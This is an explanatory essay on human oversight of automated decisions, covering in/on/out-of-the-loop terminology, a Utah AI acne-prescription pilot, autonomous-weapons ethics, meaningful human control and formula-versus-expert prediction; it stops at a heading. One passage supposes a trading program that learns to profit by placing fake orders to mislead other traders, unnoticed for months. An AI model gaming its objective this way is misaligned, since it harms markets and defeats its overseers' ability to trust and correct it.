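# Humans in and out of the loop: automated decisions and the charge that people become parts of a superior will

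## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Automated decision systems are machines and programs that select an action and often carry it out. They place orders on stock exchanges, brake cars, fire at incoming shells and, since October 2026 in the US state of Utah, prescribe acne cream. Some wait for a person before they act, some act while a person watches, and some act when nobody can intervene. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe the difference by the person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action, carries it out and takes in the result.

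With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can decide or stop an individual action once the system has started. For example, a trading program can propose an order and wait for a trader to approve it, send orders by itself while a trader watches and can shut it off, or trade overnight with nobody there to stop it.

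Much of the argument over these arrangements is about errors, speed and who is responsible for harm. A less practical complaint is that people who work inside automated systems or live under them become parts of something whose aims are not their own. Both are hard to assess without knowing what a person in a given system can do, and the usual labels are a poor guide to that.

### Origins of the vocabulary

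The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

A two-way split has no room for shared work, and shared work was what engineers of undersea robots needed to describe. Fully autonomous vehicles were beyond the technology of the 1970s, and steering a mechanical arm by hand through murky water was slow. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer might divide such a job, and drew up a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated it for automation in general. In substance the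 levels run as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
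8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer selects and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The border between "in" and "on" the loop runs between levels five and six. If the person does nothing, because they are asleep, distracted or swamped with other cases, the machine does not act at level five but goes ahead at level six. From level seven upwards nobody can prevent the individual action, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about it later.

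"On the loop" entered military planning three decades after the scale. In May 2009 a US Air Force document on drones predicted that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Intentful's *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, a blogger's history of the two phrases, quotes this line and points to the document's staffing figures. Fifty combat air patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570 if one pilot could handle several aircraft. By 2020 the stated reason was speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to make decisions "at the speed of relevance", though he wanted people to keep making certain decisions for moral reasons.

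The three-way split became widely used through a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so without any human input (out of the loop). It called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which included both out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that they are effectively out of the loop. As Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" was broader and included every human-supervised weapon, however good the supervision, so officials and campaigners can use the term "autonomous weapons" for different sets of weapons.

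### Which loop?

Whether a person is in the loop can depend on which loop is meant, even for the same weapon. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card for British defence project teams, uses the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, to ask whether a human is in the loop. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance to the target.

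DiNapoli finds the same thing in a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who sets it, cancels it and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of managing speed and distance. His military example is the "loyal wingman", a drone that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared the human pilot to someone calling plays for a team, which might put the pilot in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would place the pilot out of the loop, because he counts anyone who only gives the initial order as out of it.

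The British card also lists humans over the loop (strategic oversight without detailed control), beside the loop (working in partnership with the machine) and after the loop (reviewing what it did). Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop or AI-in-the-Loop?* that the usual phrase often reverses the roles, since in many systems described that way the person is in control and the AI helps. Adding labels doesn't settle which decision a speaker means, so it is more useful to ask who chooses the goal, the category of target and the individual target, and who decides whether to abort.

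For the missile, commanders choose the goal, such as keeping hostile aircraft out of an area. Rules of engagement set the category of target by defining what counts as hostile, and the pilot chooses the individual target. Whether anyone can call the missile off after launch depends separately on the hardware. For a defensive gun that responds automatically to incoming shells, people choose the goal and category in advance, the gun selects each shell, and an operator may be able to make it cease fire. A trading program is usually more like the gun than the missile. The firm sets the goal (profit, within a limit on losses) and the list of securities, the program selects each order, and somebody can switch it off.

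Somebody chose the goal in practically every system of this kind, so an official who wants to reassure the public can define the loop broadly enough to include a human. A critic can say there is no human in the loop by counting only the last seconds of flight. Britain's policy is that its weapons will always operate under human control. That policy allows the AMRAAM, but a listener can't tell what else it allows until someone specifies which of the four choices stays with a person. DiNapoli would have the Defense Department replace all loop language with "meaningful human control", which requires that people have enough information, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. That may be the better standard for a law, but the older words still work for describing a system if the speaker says which choice they refer to.

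### Tests of a real decision point

Even when the choice has been named, the person may not be able to make it. DiNapoli objects, among other things, that "human in the loop" sets no threshold. The phrase covers both a person who studies each case for an hour and one who clicks "approve" every two seconds. A person can make the choice only if there is a decision point, a moment when they can say yes or no and the outcome depends on the answer. Three tests help to find one.

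Time is the easiest to check. If a system allows ten seconds for a veto and a competent check takes a minute, the veto is of little use except against errors visible at a glance. A heavy workload has the same effect as a short deadline. By the Air Force's 2009 figures, each pilot would have had about a quarter as much attention to give each patrol as before, so the staffing plan would also have reduced how closely people watched, whether or not anyone intended that.

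The person also needs information, and in particular something besides the machine's own verdict. An operator whose screen shows only the word "hostile" and a confidence score can delay an attack, but has no means of telling a correct identification from a mistaken one. (Having the evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.)

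The person also needs the authority to refuse. Their refusal has to stop the action, and they have to be able to refuse without ruinous consequences. If an employer treats every refusal as a fault to explain, the person has little power to refuse in practice, even if the manual grants it.

A person who fails any one of these tests has only nominal control. They can approve a decision on paper but lack the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Supporters of autonomous weapons recognise this problem too. Human Rights Watch cites Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots and wanted a human override on them, but thought oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

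### A worked example: acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. The pilot is a convenient test case because it moves through several of these arrangements on a published schedule. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. It serves adults, offers no oral drugs and does not cover severe acne. People have thus fixed the goal and the category, but control of the individual prescription changes from stage to stage.

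For the first 100 patients, no prescription goes out without a physician's approval. (Two physicians review each one independently, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).) This is level five, a human in the loop. The physicians should have enough time, since the stage lasts at least four weeks and so averages 25 patients a week or fewer. Whether they have enough information depends on whether they look at the scan and the answers themselves or only at the proposed treatment. They have the authority to keep a prescription from a patient by refusing it. But the company may not move to the next stage unless the AI and the physicians agree 95% of the time, so if each patient gets one prescription, a sixth disagreement would hold it back. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, belongs to the physician team that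 oversees the pilot. A reviewer with such a tie has a reason to agree with the AI in borderline cases, whether or not he acts on it.

In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology describes this review as daily, the company's post as at least weekly. Either way it is level seven, and the human is out of the loop for the act of prescribing. But a course of acne treatment lasts much longer than a week, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026) reports that patients check in weekly. A physician who spots a poor choice can still change the prescription, so the human is on the loop if the loop is the whole treatment. A later review cannot undo a missile strike, which is one reason the same label can be tolerable in a clinic and alarming in a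 war.

After that, a physician checks only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology says the check is weekly, while the company's post describes a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. By the company's figures, physicians would never see about nine in ten routine prescriptions. A sample of this size can reveal that a system has gone badly wrong, but it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issued 500 prescriptions in a month and five were unsuitable without causing any side effect that a patient would report. A 10% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the five, and checking it would not help patients outside the sample.

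People are also in the loop for the acne pilot as a whole. Each change of stage requires the state's written approval, as well as meeting the agreement target and having zero serious adverse events, and the state receives monthly reports. It matters which people have this control, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar schedule, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce issued its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) the next day. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's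 AI office declined to suspend the pilot, finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". The office may well have been right, but the board, which had clinical expertise and time to object, had no power to stop the programme. State officials told KSL that board members took part in planning the acne pilot.

### Four positions

The 95% target gives the first-stage physicians two roles. Each time a physician agrees or disagrees with the AI, she decides a patient's prescription and contributes to the score that determines when the system can operate without her approval. One can see this as ordinary caution, like a hospital's supervision of a trainee, or as turning the physician's judgement into a means of measuring the system that replaces it.

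In this second view, the person serves an optimising process, which is anything that repeatedly selects what scores better on some measure, such as a trading program, a market or natural selection. Critics of automation use "superior will" to mean a purpose that directs the people in a system, whether or not anyone has that purpose.

Defenders of human decision-making say some actions should wait for a person's approval, because a person may catch the machine's mistakes and can be held responsible for the result. Their opponents reply that where a machine decides better or faster, requiring a person's approval adds delay and error that harm the people it is supposed to protect. The component thesis is the claim that automation reduces people to replaceable, faulty parts of a process whose aims are not theirs. A few writers accept a similar description but conclude that the process is worth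 more than the people in it, and that people ought to serve it.

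## The case for keeping a human decision

The most familiar reason for keeping a person in a decision is that they may catch the machine's mistakes. How often reviewers do so is an empirical question, and the reason gets weaker as machines improve. Many philosophers and lawyers who want a human decision have therefore looked for reasons that would hold even if the machine were very accurate. They argue that somebody has to answer for a serious harm, that anyone facing death or punishment is owed consideration by another person, and that moral judgment is not a kind of calculation. These arguments don't all support the same arrangement, and having a person approve or reject each action may satisfy none of them.

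### Responsibility

When an ordinary machine causes harm, it is usually clear who is to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle to explain why. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, whether written or simply understood, transfer control from the maker to the user by telling her how the product will behave, which lets her decide what happens.

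Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole without any operator having steered it there. The programmer can say that her method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, which she never saw. He makes the same point about a lift that learns the traffic of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error while people are using it, even a more careful programmer could not have removed every error.

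Such a case is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame because nobody chose the machine's behaviour or could have foreseen it. In outline, the argument is this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that learns while it operates acts partly on what it has learned since it left its maker.
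3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict or control some of its actions.
4. So when those actions do harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, and he wanted law and morality to find a way to accommodate the responsibility gap. People already accept some losses that are nobody's fault. For example, if a technician on Earth loses a rover in a Martian sandstorm while steering it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to travel, society bears the loss.

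Killing is harder to write off. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turns the gap into an objection to a class of weapons, which amounts to adding three steps:

5. A just war requires that somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
6. The machine can't bear responsibility, because nobody can punish it.
7. It is therefore wrong to fight with weapons whose killings typically fall into the gap.

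Sparrow defends the fifth step mainly by appeal to respect. He argues that killing enemies when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their families have a right to know who decided and why. He adds a practical reason, which is that courts can't prosecute war crimes without identifying culprits. The last step includes the word "typically" because every war has accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, and Sparrow objects only to a weapon that makes such deaths normal.

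Sparrow's test case is a crewless aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that it could pick wrong targets, and in any case blaming them for what it learned to do would be like blaming parents for the acts of their grown children. The commanding officer ordered the mission, and armies hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, but an artillery officer chooses the target and this officer did not. Sparrow also considers punishing the machine by docking its wages or giving it electric shocks, and concludes that neither would be punishment unless it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of soldiers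 would defeat the purpose of building it.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. People can often foresee a kind of action even when they can't predict a particular instance of it. The lift's maker could not know that this executive would wait on that floor, but could easily guess that a lift trained to reduce average waits would sometimes strand somebody. The maker could have programmed it to send a car to anyone who had waited five minutes. Likewise, an officer who launches a weapon without finding out how it treats surrendering soldiers has made a bad choice of her own.

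*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses two careful versions of this reply. The philosopher Susanne Burri holds that a conscientious officer will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible, and that an officer who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich holds that an officer has the necessary control over an outcome if she could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without the order. The outcome can be a probability, so an officer might control whether a village faces a one-in-a-thousand risk without controlling any particular shot.

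Amoroso and Tamburrini think this works only where the officer knows that the battlefield resembles the one she planned for. She often can't know that on a crowded battlefield, where other machines react to hers. If the weapon then makes a bizarre error, she can truthfully say that she did not expect it, and a conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. The engineers, the manufacturer and the officials who tested the weapon can each say that their own part was small. A state could agree to pay for all the damage regardless of fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation is not a substitute for punishment.

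An officer who could not judge what the weapon would do could still have declined to use it, so there will usually be somebody to blame for taking the risk. But she is less guilty than a pilot who bombed the same soldiers deliberately, because the pilot would be a war criminal and she might be merely reckless. Philosophers disagree about whether that missing guilt matters. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of some killer robots on the same just-war assumptions that Sparrow makes, and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. Sparrow has a decent answer, which is that child soldiers also make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control, and we don't think the children are fully responsible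 for them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it requires a person who can fairly be held responsible for the harm, and the person who approves each shot may not be that person. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot fires at a target wrongly marked "foe". He made the final decision, but he relied on a classification he could not check. Adding human approval to such a system could make matters worse by providing someone to blame who could not have known about the error.

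### Dignity

Responsibility matters most after something has gone wrong, but the argument from dignity applies even when nothing has. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. He argues that it should not, however well it performs, and that nobody may take human lives without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force.

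The reason is easiest to see in a court. Suppose that two people are guilty of the same offence and receive the same correct sentence. A judge hears the first, while a program that has never made a mistake sentences the second from the case file. For Asaro, due process is essentially the right to question the rules and whether they fit one's case, and to appeal to somebody's understanding. The second defendant has lost that, although a hearing would have changed nothing. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to eviction, deportation and the denial of healthcare. (Few patients would feel wronged because a machine chose their acne cream, so the argument needs some threshold of seriousness. He places it at decisions that override human rights.)

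Soldiers don't give each other hearings before they shoot, but Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a person should still make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each life lost. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing or carrying a wounded friend may hold his fire even though the law lets him shoot. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) describes what is lost when a machine decides as the chance to appeal to shared humanity. Such an appeal may rarely succeed in battle, but a machine's target has nobody to make it to. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because killing becomes a matter of authorisation and routine.

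One reply is that shells and mines don't deliberate either. A gun crew may never see the people its shells kill, yet few critics of autonomous weapons want to abolish artillery. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that a robot following its algorithms no more disrespects a soldier than a lion disrespects the prey it hunts.

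The lion is a poor comparison because nobody sends it. An emperor who sets lions on his prisoners disrespects them, and the complaint about autonomous weapons is likewise about the people who use them. The comparison with mines doesn't help the reply much either. Sparrow thinks part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody decides who dies, and Asaro counts mines among the precursors of the weapons he wants to ban.

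Artillery is a better objection, because an officer who shells a trench does not weigh the case of each soldier in it. If that is permissible, dignity can't require that somebody consider every victim as an individual. It might still require somebody to decide on this attack, against these people, at this place and time. The artillery officer makes that decision, but someone who releases a weapon to search a district for several hours does not, since she can't know whom it will find. This weaker requirement fits Asaro's demand for a decision in each use of force, and it preserves a difference between artillery and a weapon that searches for its targets. But the difference is one of degree, because the officer decides less about anyone in particular as theiterval between the order and the explosion grows and the area widens.

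Sparrow's own *Robots and Respect* (2016) is similarly qualified. It finds the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a ban. Defenders of the argument also need to acknowledge that it could lead to more deaths. If a machine killed one civilian where human soldiers would have killed ten, insisting on human consideration would mean nine more people died, and it's not obvious that those nine would think this had better respected their dignity.

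### Judgment

Asaro's principle assumes that people bring something to a decision that a machine does not. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on Catholic teaching, Pope Leo XIV identifies this as moral judgment, which he distinguishes from calculation. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the social question during the first industrial revolution. Leo XIV writes about the "safeguarding of the human person" in a time of artificial intelligence and attacks what popes have called the technocratic paradigm.

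In paragraphs 198 to 200, Leo holds that because moral judgment is not calculation, decisions about lethal force must be traceable and the force itself must remain under human control. Both requirements fit the premise, because if only people can judge morally, nobody has morally judged a killing that no person decided on.

The law of war gives some secular support for keeping a human decision. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Asaro uses the Red Cross's guidance on what counts as direct participation to show how much interpretation the law requires. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, in one causal step, and be designed to support one side in the conflict against another. A farmer who shoots at soldiers entering his yard is a legitimate target if he is fighting for the other side, but not if he is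 defending his family from soldiers who have come to rob and kill them. The two scenes might look identical from the air, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what the farmer is doing and why.

The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but there is no common unit for comparing civilian lives with, say, the destruction of a bridge. Asaro reads the rule as imposing a duty to deliberate about the lives that would be lost, not prescribing a calculation, so a machine that output the right number would not have fulfilled that duty.

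The first of the two claims in this argument is that machines can't do what good judges do, because nobody can write moral judgment down as rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes a claim of this kind to the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, and rejects it. As a claim about capability, it has become less plausible. Matthias had already pointed out in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers can't state. In 2012 Asaro knew of no program that could draw insight from contradictory readings of a case, but language models now routinely set out rival readings of a legal dispute.

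Systems that learn to distinguish objects can make strange errors. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine could therefore make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would avoid. This is a good reason to want a person nearby, but it concerns only accuracy and would disappear if engineers fixed the problem.

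The other claim is that even a machine that got every case right would not be judging, because it would not be acting for moral reasons. Better engineering can't refute this. But the claim needs a further premise to explain why a correct decision made without judgment wrongs anyone. The most plausible premise is that people are owed consideration by someone who understands what is at stake for them, which turns the argument from judgment into the argument from dignity. Leo's demand for traceable decisions is stronger on its own. When a network has learned something that its trainers can't state, the people who use it need some other basis for calling its decisions their own.

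### Meaningful human control

The usual name for that basis is meaningful human control, the requirement that DiNapoli wanted to substitute for all talk about loops. Richard Moyes, head of the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with him, gives its history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Moyes asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which meant, among other things, adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who plan and carry out the attack. He specified individual attacks to limit how far and how long a weapon could operate after someone released it.

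The phrase was deliberately vague. Roff reports that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate, and as late as 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini described the requirement as "little more than an empty box". People who agreed on the words have interpreted them differently. Asaro wants a human decision about each attack. Roff says that control here means rules and processes that people set up and govern, and that it never meant physical control of the weapon. Even an archer cannot control an arrow after releasing it. She also warns that requiring a person to pull the trigger could lead an army to use an unguided mortar instead of a more accurate weapon that would do less harm.

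Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a theory of what such control requires. They adapt an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia stops him going outdoors to help an injured neighbour fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't respond to it. Someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons he responds to are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how people decide, so they apply two similar conditions to the people and devices together.

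They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This is a matter of what would happen if things were different. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a depot, but not if there are children inside. The system tracks her reasons only if all of the following are true:

- If there were children in the depot, the system would detect them.
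- If there were none, it would not report any.
- If it detected children, it would hold its fire.

Tracking, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, depends on how far a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, whereas engineers usually think of control as the operator's causal influence on the machine. A good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very reliably. It did this by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

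The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame her for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver was too drunk to control the car when it crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap if the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates what it can do. This gap is more ordinary than Sparrow's. It requires only that two groups of people each misjudge what the other is doing, not that a machine has a mind of its own, and training the commander could close it.

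A system can meet the conditions for meaningful human control without being good. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from combatants, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control of it and is guilty of a crime.

### Control with and without a button

The two conditions sort cases differently from the labels "in" and "out of" the loop. Suppose an operator is in the loop but has only nominal control. She has two seconds to approve an attack on a vehicle, and she sees only the word "hostile" and a percentage. The program learned from photographs in which most of the military trucks were on dirt roads, so it treats a dirt road as evidence of a military truck. When a school bus turns onto a dirt road, the program labels it hostile and she approves the attack.

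The operator is in the loop, and she caused the deaths by a deliberate act. But tracking fails, because she wanted to hit trucks and spare children, yet would have pressed the button whatever the vehicle was. Tracing also fails if the programmers knew the training pictures were poor but assumed operators would check each target, while her commander thought the program almost infallible. Asaro, who favors a human decision more strongly than most, says that a person in this position "may be no better than an automaton", and that it is irresponsible to design systems that put people there.

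A gun that protects a base from incoming shells can meet both conditions even though nobody approves any of its shots. Once switched on, it fires automatically, too fast for anyone to stop a particular shot. The people responsible for it want to destroy shells that would hit the base and leave everything else alone. The gun fires only at objects with the speed and path of such a shell, so it would not fire at an airliner or at a shell heading for an empty field. The officer who switches it on has trained with it and knows which small, fast aircraft it might fire on by mistake. She keeps them out of the area and knows that she will answer for it if she fails.

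A trading program can meet them in the same way. Suppose it trades overnight within a loss limit and stops if its price data look wrong, and a trader who has tested it accepts responsibility for the results while she sleeps. The program would stop tracking the firm's reasons if it learned to make money by placing fake orders to mislead other traders, assuming the firm also wants to obey the law. Profits might look excellent for months before anyone noticed.

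For the gun and the trading program, preparation takes the place of a button, and it can be demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, how well its operators are trained, and whether anyone could deactivate it immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because a procedure tells them to. In their view, a weapon that started attacks by itself in an unpredictable environment would not have been under meaningful human control with the technology of 2018, though a future one might be.

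The theory doesn't specify how reliably a system must track reasons. A weapon that detects children 99 times out of 100 to some extent tracks the reason to spare them, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that users must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They also don't settle whose reasons count, though they suggest that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even when its passenger wants something else. Two people could therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a given weapon met them.

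Meeting the conditions would not satisfy everyone who wants a human decision. The gun doesn't offend anyone's dignity, because it destroys shells. But suppose a future weapon attacked people, reliably tracked every relevant reason, and had an officer who understood it and would answer for it. The objection about responsibility would no longer apply. Asaro would still forbid the weapon, because nobody would have considered those people's lives before it attacked them.

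Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules meant to respect both concerns. By default, a person would choose each target. States could agree on exceptions that let a person merely approve an attack on a target planners had already selected. For defences against shells and rockets, a veto might be enough. If a weapon relies on learned decisions or searches for targets for long periods, they would require human control closer to the default.

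## The case for letting the machine decide

Making a machine wait for a person's decision does harm whenever the person decides worse than the machine would have. Writers who would let the machine decide think this happens often enough to cause many deaths and cost a lot of money. They also think it unfair that people in the same position get different treatment depending on who handles their case. Most of their evidence comes from comparing the accuracy of people and machines. The oldest comparisons don't involve AI, and the "machine" in them is often an equation that a clerk could work out on paper.

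### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of drawing a conclusion from the same facts about somebody. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as a person thinking the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and the mechanical method as reaching the conclusion by a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

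Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A psychologist can read his file and form an opinion. A statistician can instead use the files of several hundred former prisoners to calculate how strongly facts such as age and past convictions were correlated with reoffending, and give each fact a weight. Anyone can then add up a new prisoner's score. If researchers use both methods to make predictions about a new group of prisoners, they can check a few years later which was right more often.

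Meehl could find only about 20 comparisons of this kind, and the formula did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. By the 1990s there were 136, covering many kinds of prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled these studies and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. In roughly half the studies or more, then, neither method had a large advantage, so experts often did about as well as the formula. But a tie is a fairly good result for the formula, since it costs almost nothing to use.

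Meehl also gave the standard example of what a formula misses. An equation might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but if we hear that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the prediction, because the equation has no term for broken legs. An expert who overruled the formula only in such cases would predict more accurately than the formula alone. Studies of people and machines deciding together can test whether real experts are this restrained.

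A less obvious weakness is that the parole formula learns from offences the police recorded. If they patrol one district more heavily, its residents will have longer records for the same behaviour, and a formula that rates them as more dangerous will look accurate. The follow-up study won't expose the mistake, because it relies on records from the same police. A formula can therefore outperform a psychologist by predicting recorded offences rather than actual ones. A psychologist who reads the same file may well be misled too, so this is no reason to prefer her opinion.

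Meehl was himself a psychotherapist, and in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) he credited clinicians with certain unique abilities, though he did not think these showed in prediction. His formulas often included interviewers' ratings, so he wanted to take away only the clinician's last step, combining the facts into a verdict.

### Noise

Formulas have an advantage partly because they give the same answer every time. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein examine unwanted variation in people's judgments of the same case, which they call noise. At one insurance company, underwriters independently priced the same risks. Executives had expected any two of them to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, as when one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another asks for $16,700. These errors don't cancel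 out, because the company loses money when it charges too little and loses customers when it charges too much.

Noise is different from bias, which is an error that most judgments share. For judgments that have a right answer, the two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right price for a policy is $13,000, and half the underwriters quote $10,000 while the rest quote $16,000. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their noise is $3,000 and their mean squared error is 9 million. A formula that always quotes $14,000 has a bias of $1,000 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 1 million, one ninth of the underwriters'.

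Asaro's argument from dignity was that a defendant sentenced by a program has lost something, even if the sentence is correct. Critics of noise can answer that sentencing by human judges has its own unfairness, since the sentence depends partly on which judge was free that day.

A formula makes the same error for everybody, which the equation does not capture. A sentencing formula that was too harsh on young men would be too harsh on all of them, and none could hope for a lenient judge. But it is easier to find and correct a fault in one formula than in the habits of several hundred judges. It is also unclear which variation is unwanted. Nobody would defend a difference between two judges that arose because one was tired, but they may differ because they disagree about what punishment is for. A formula settles that disagreement in favour of whoever wrote it. Some machines are also noisy.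 A language model, for example, can give different answers to the same question.

### Investors

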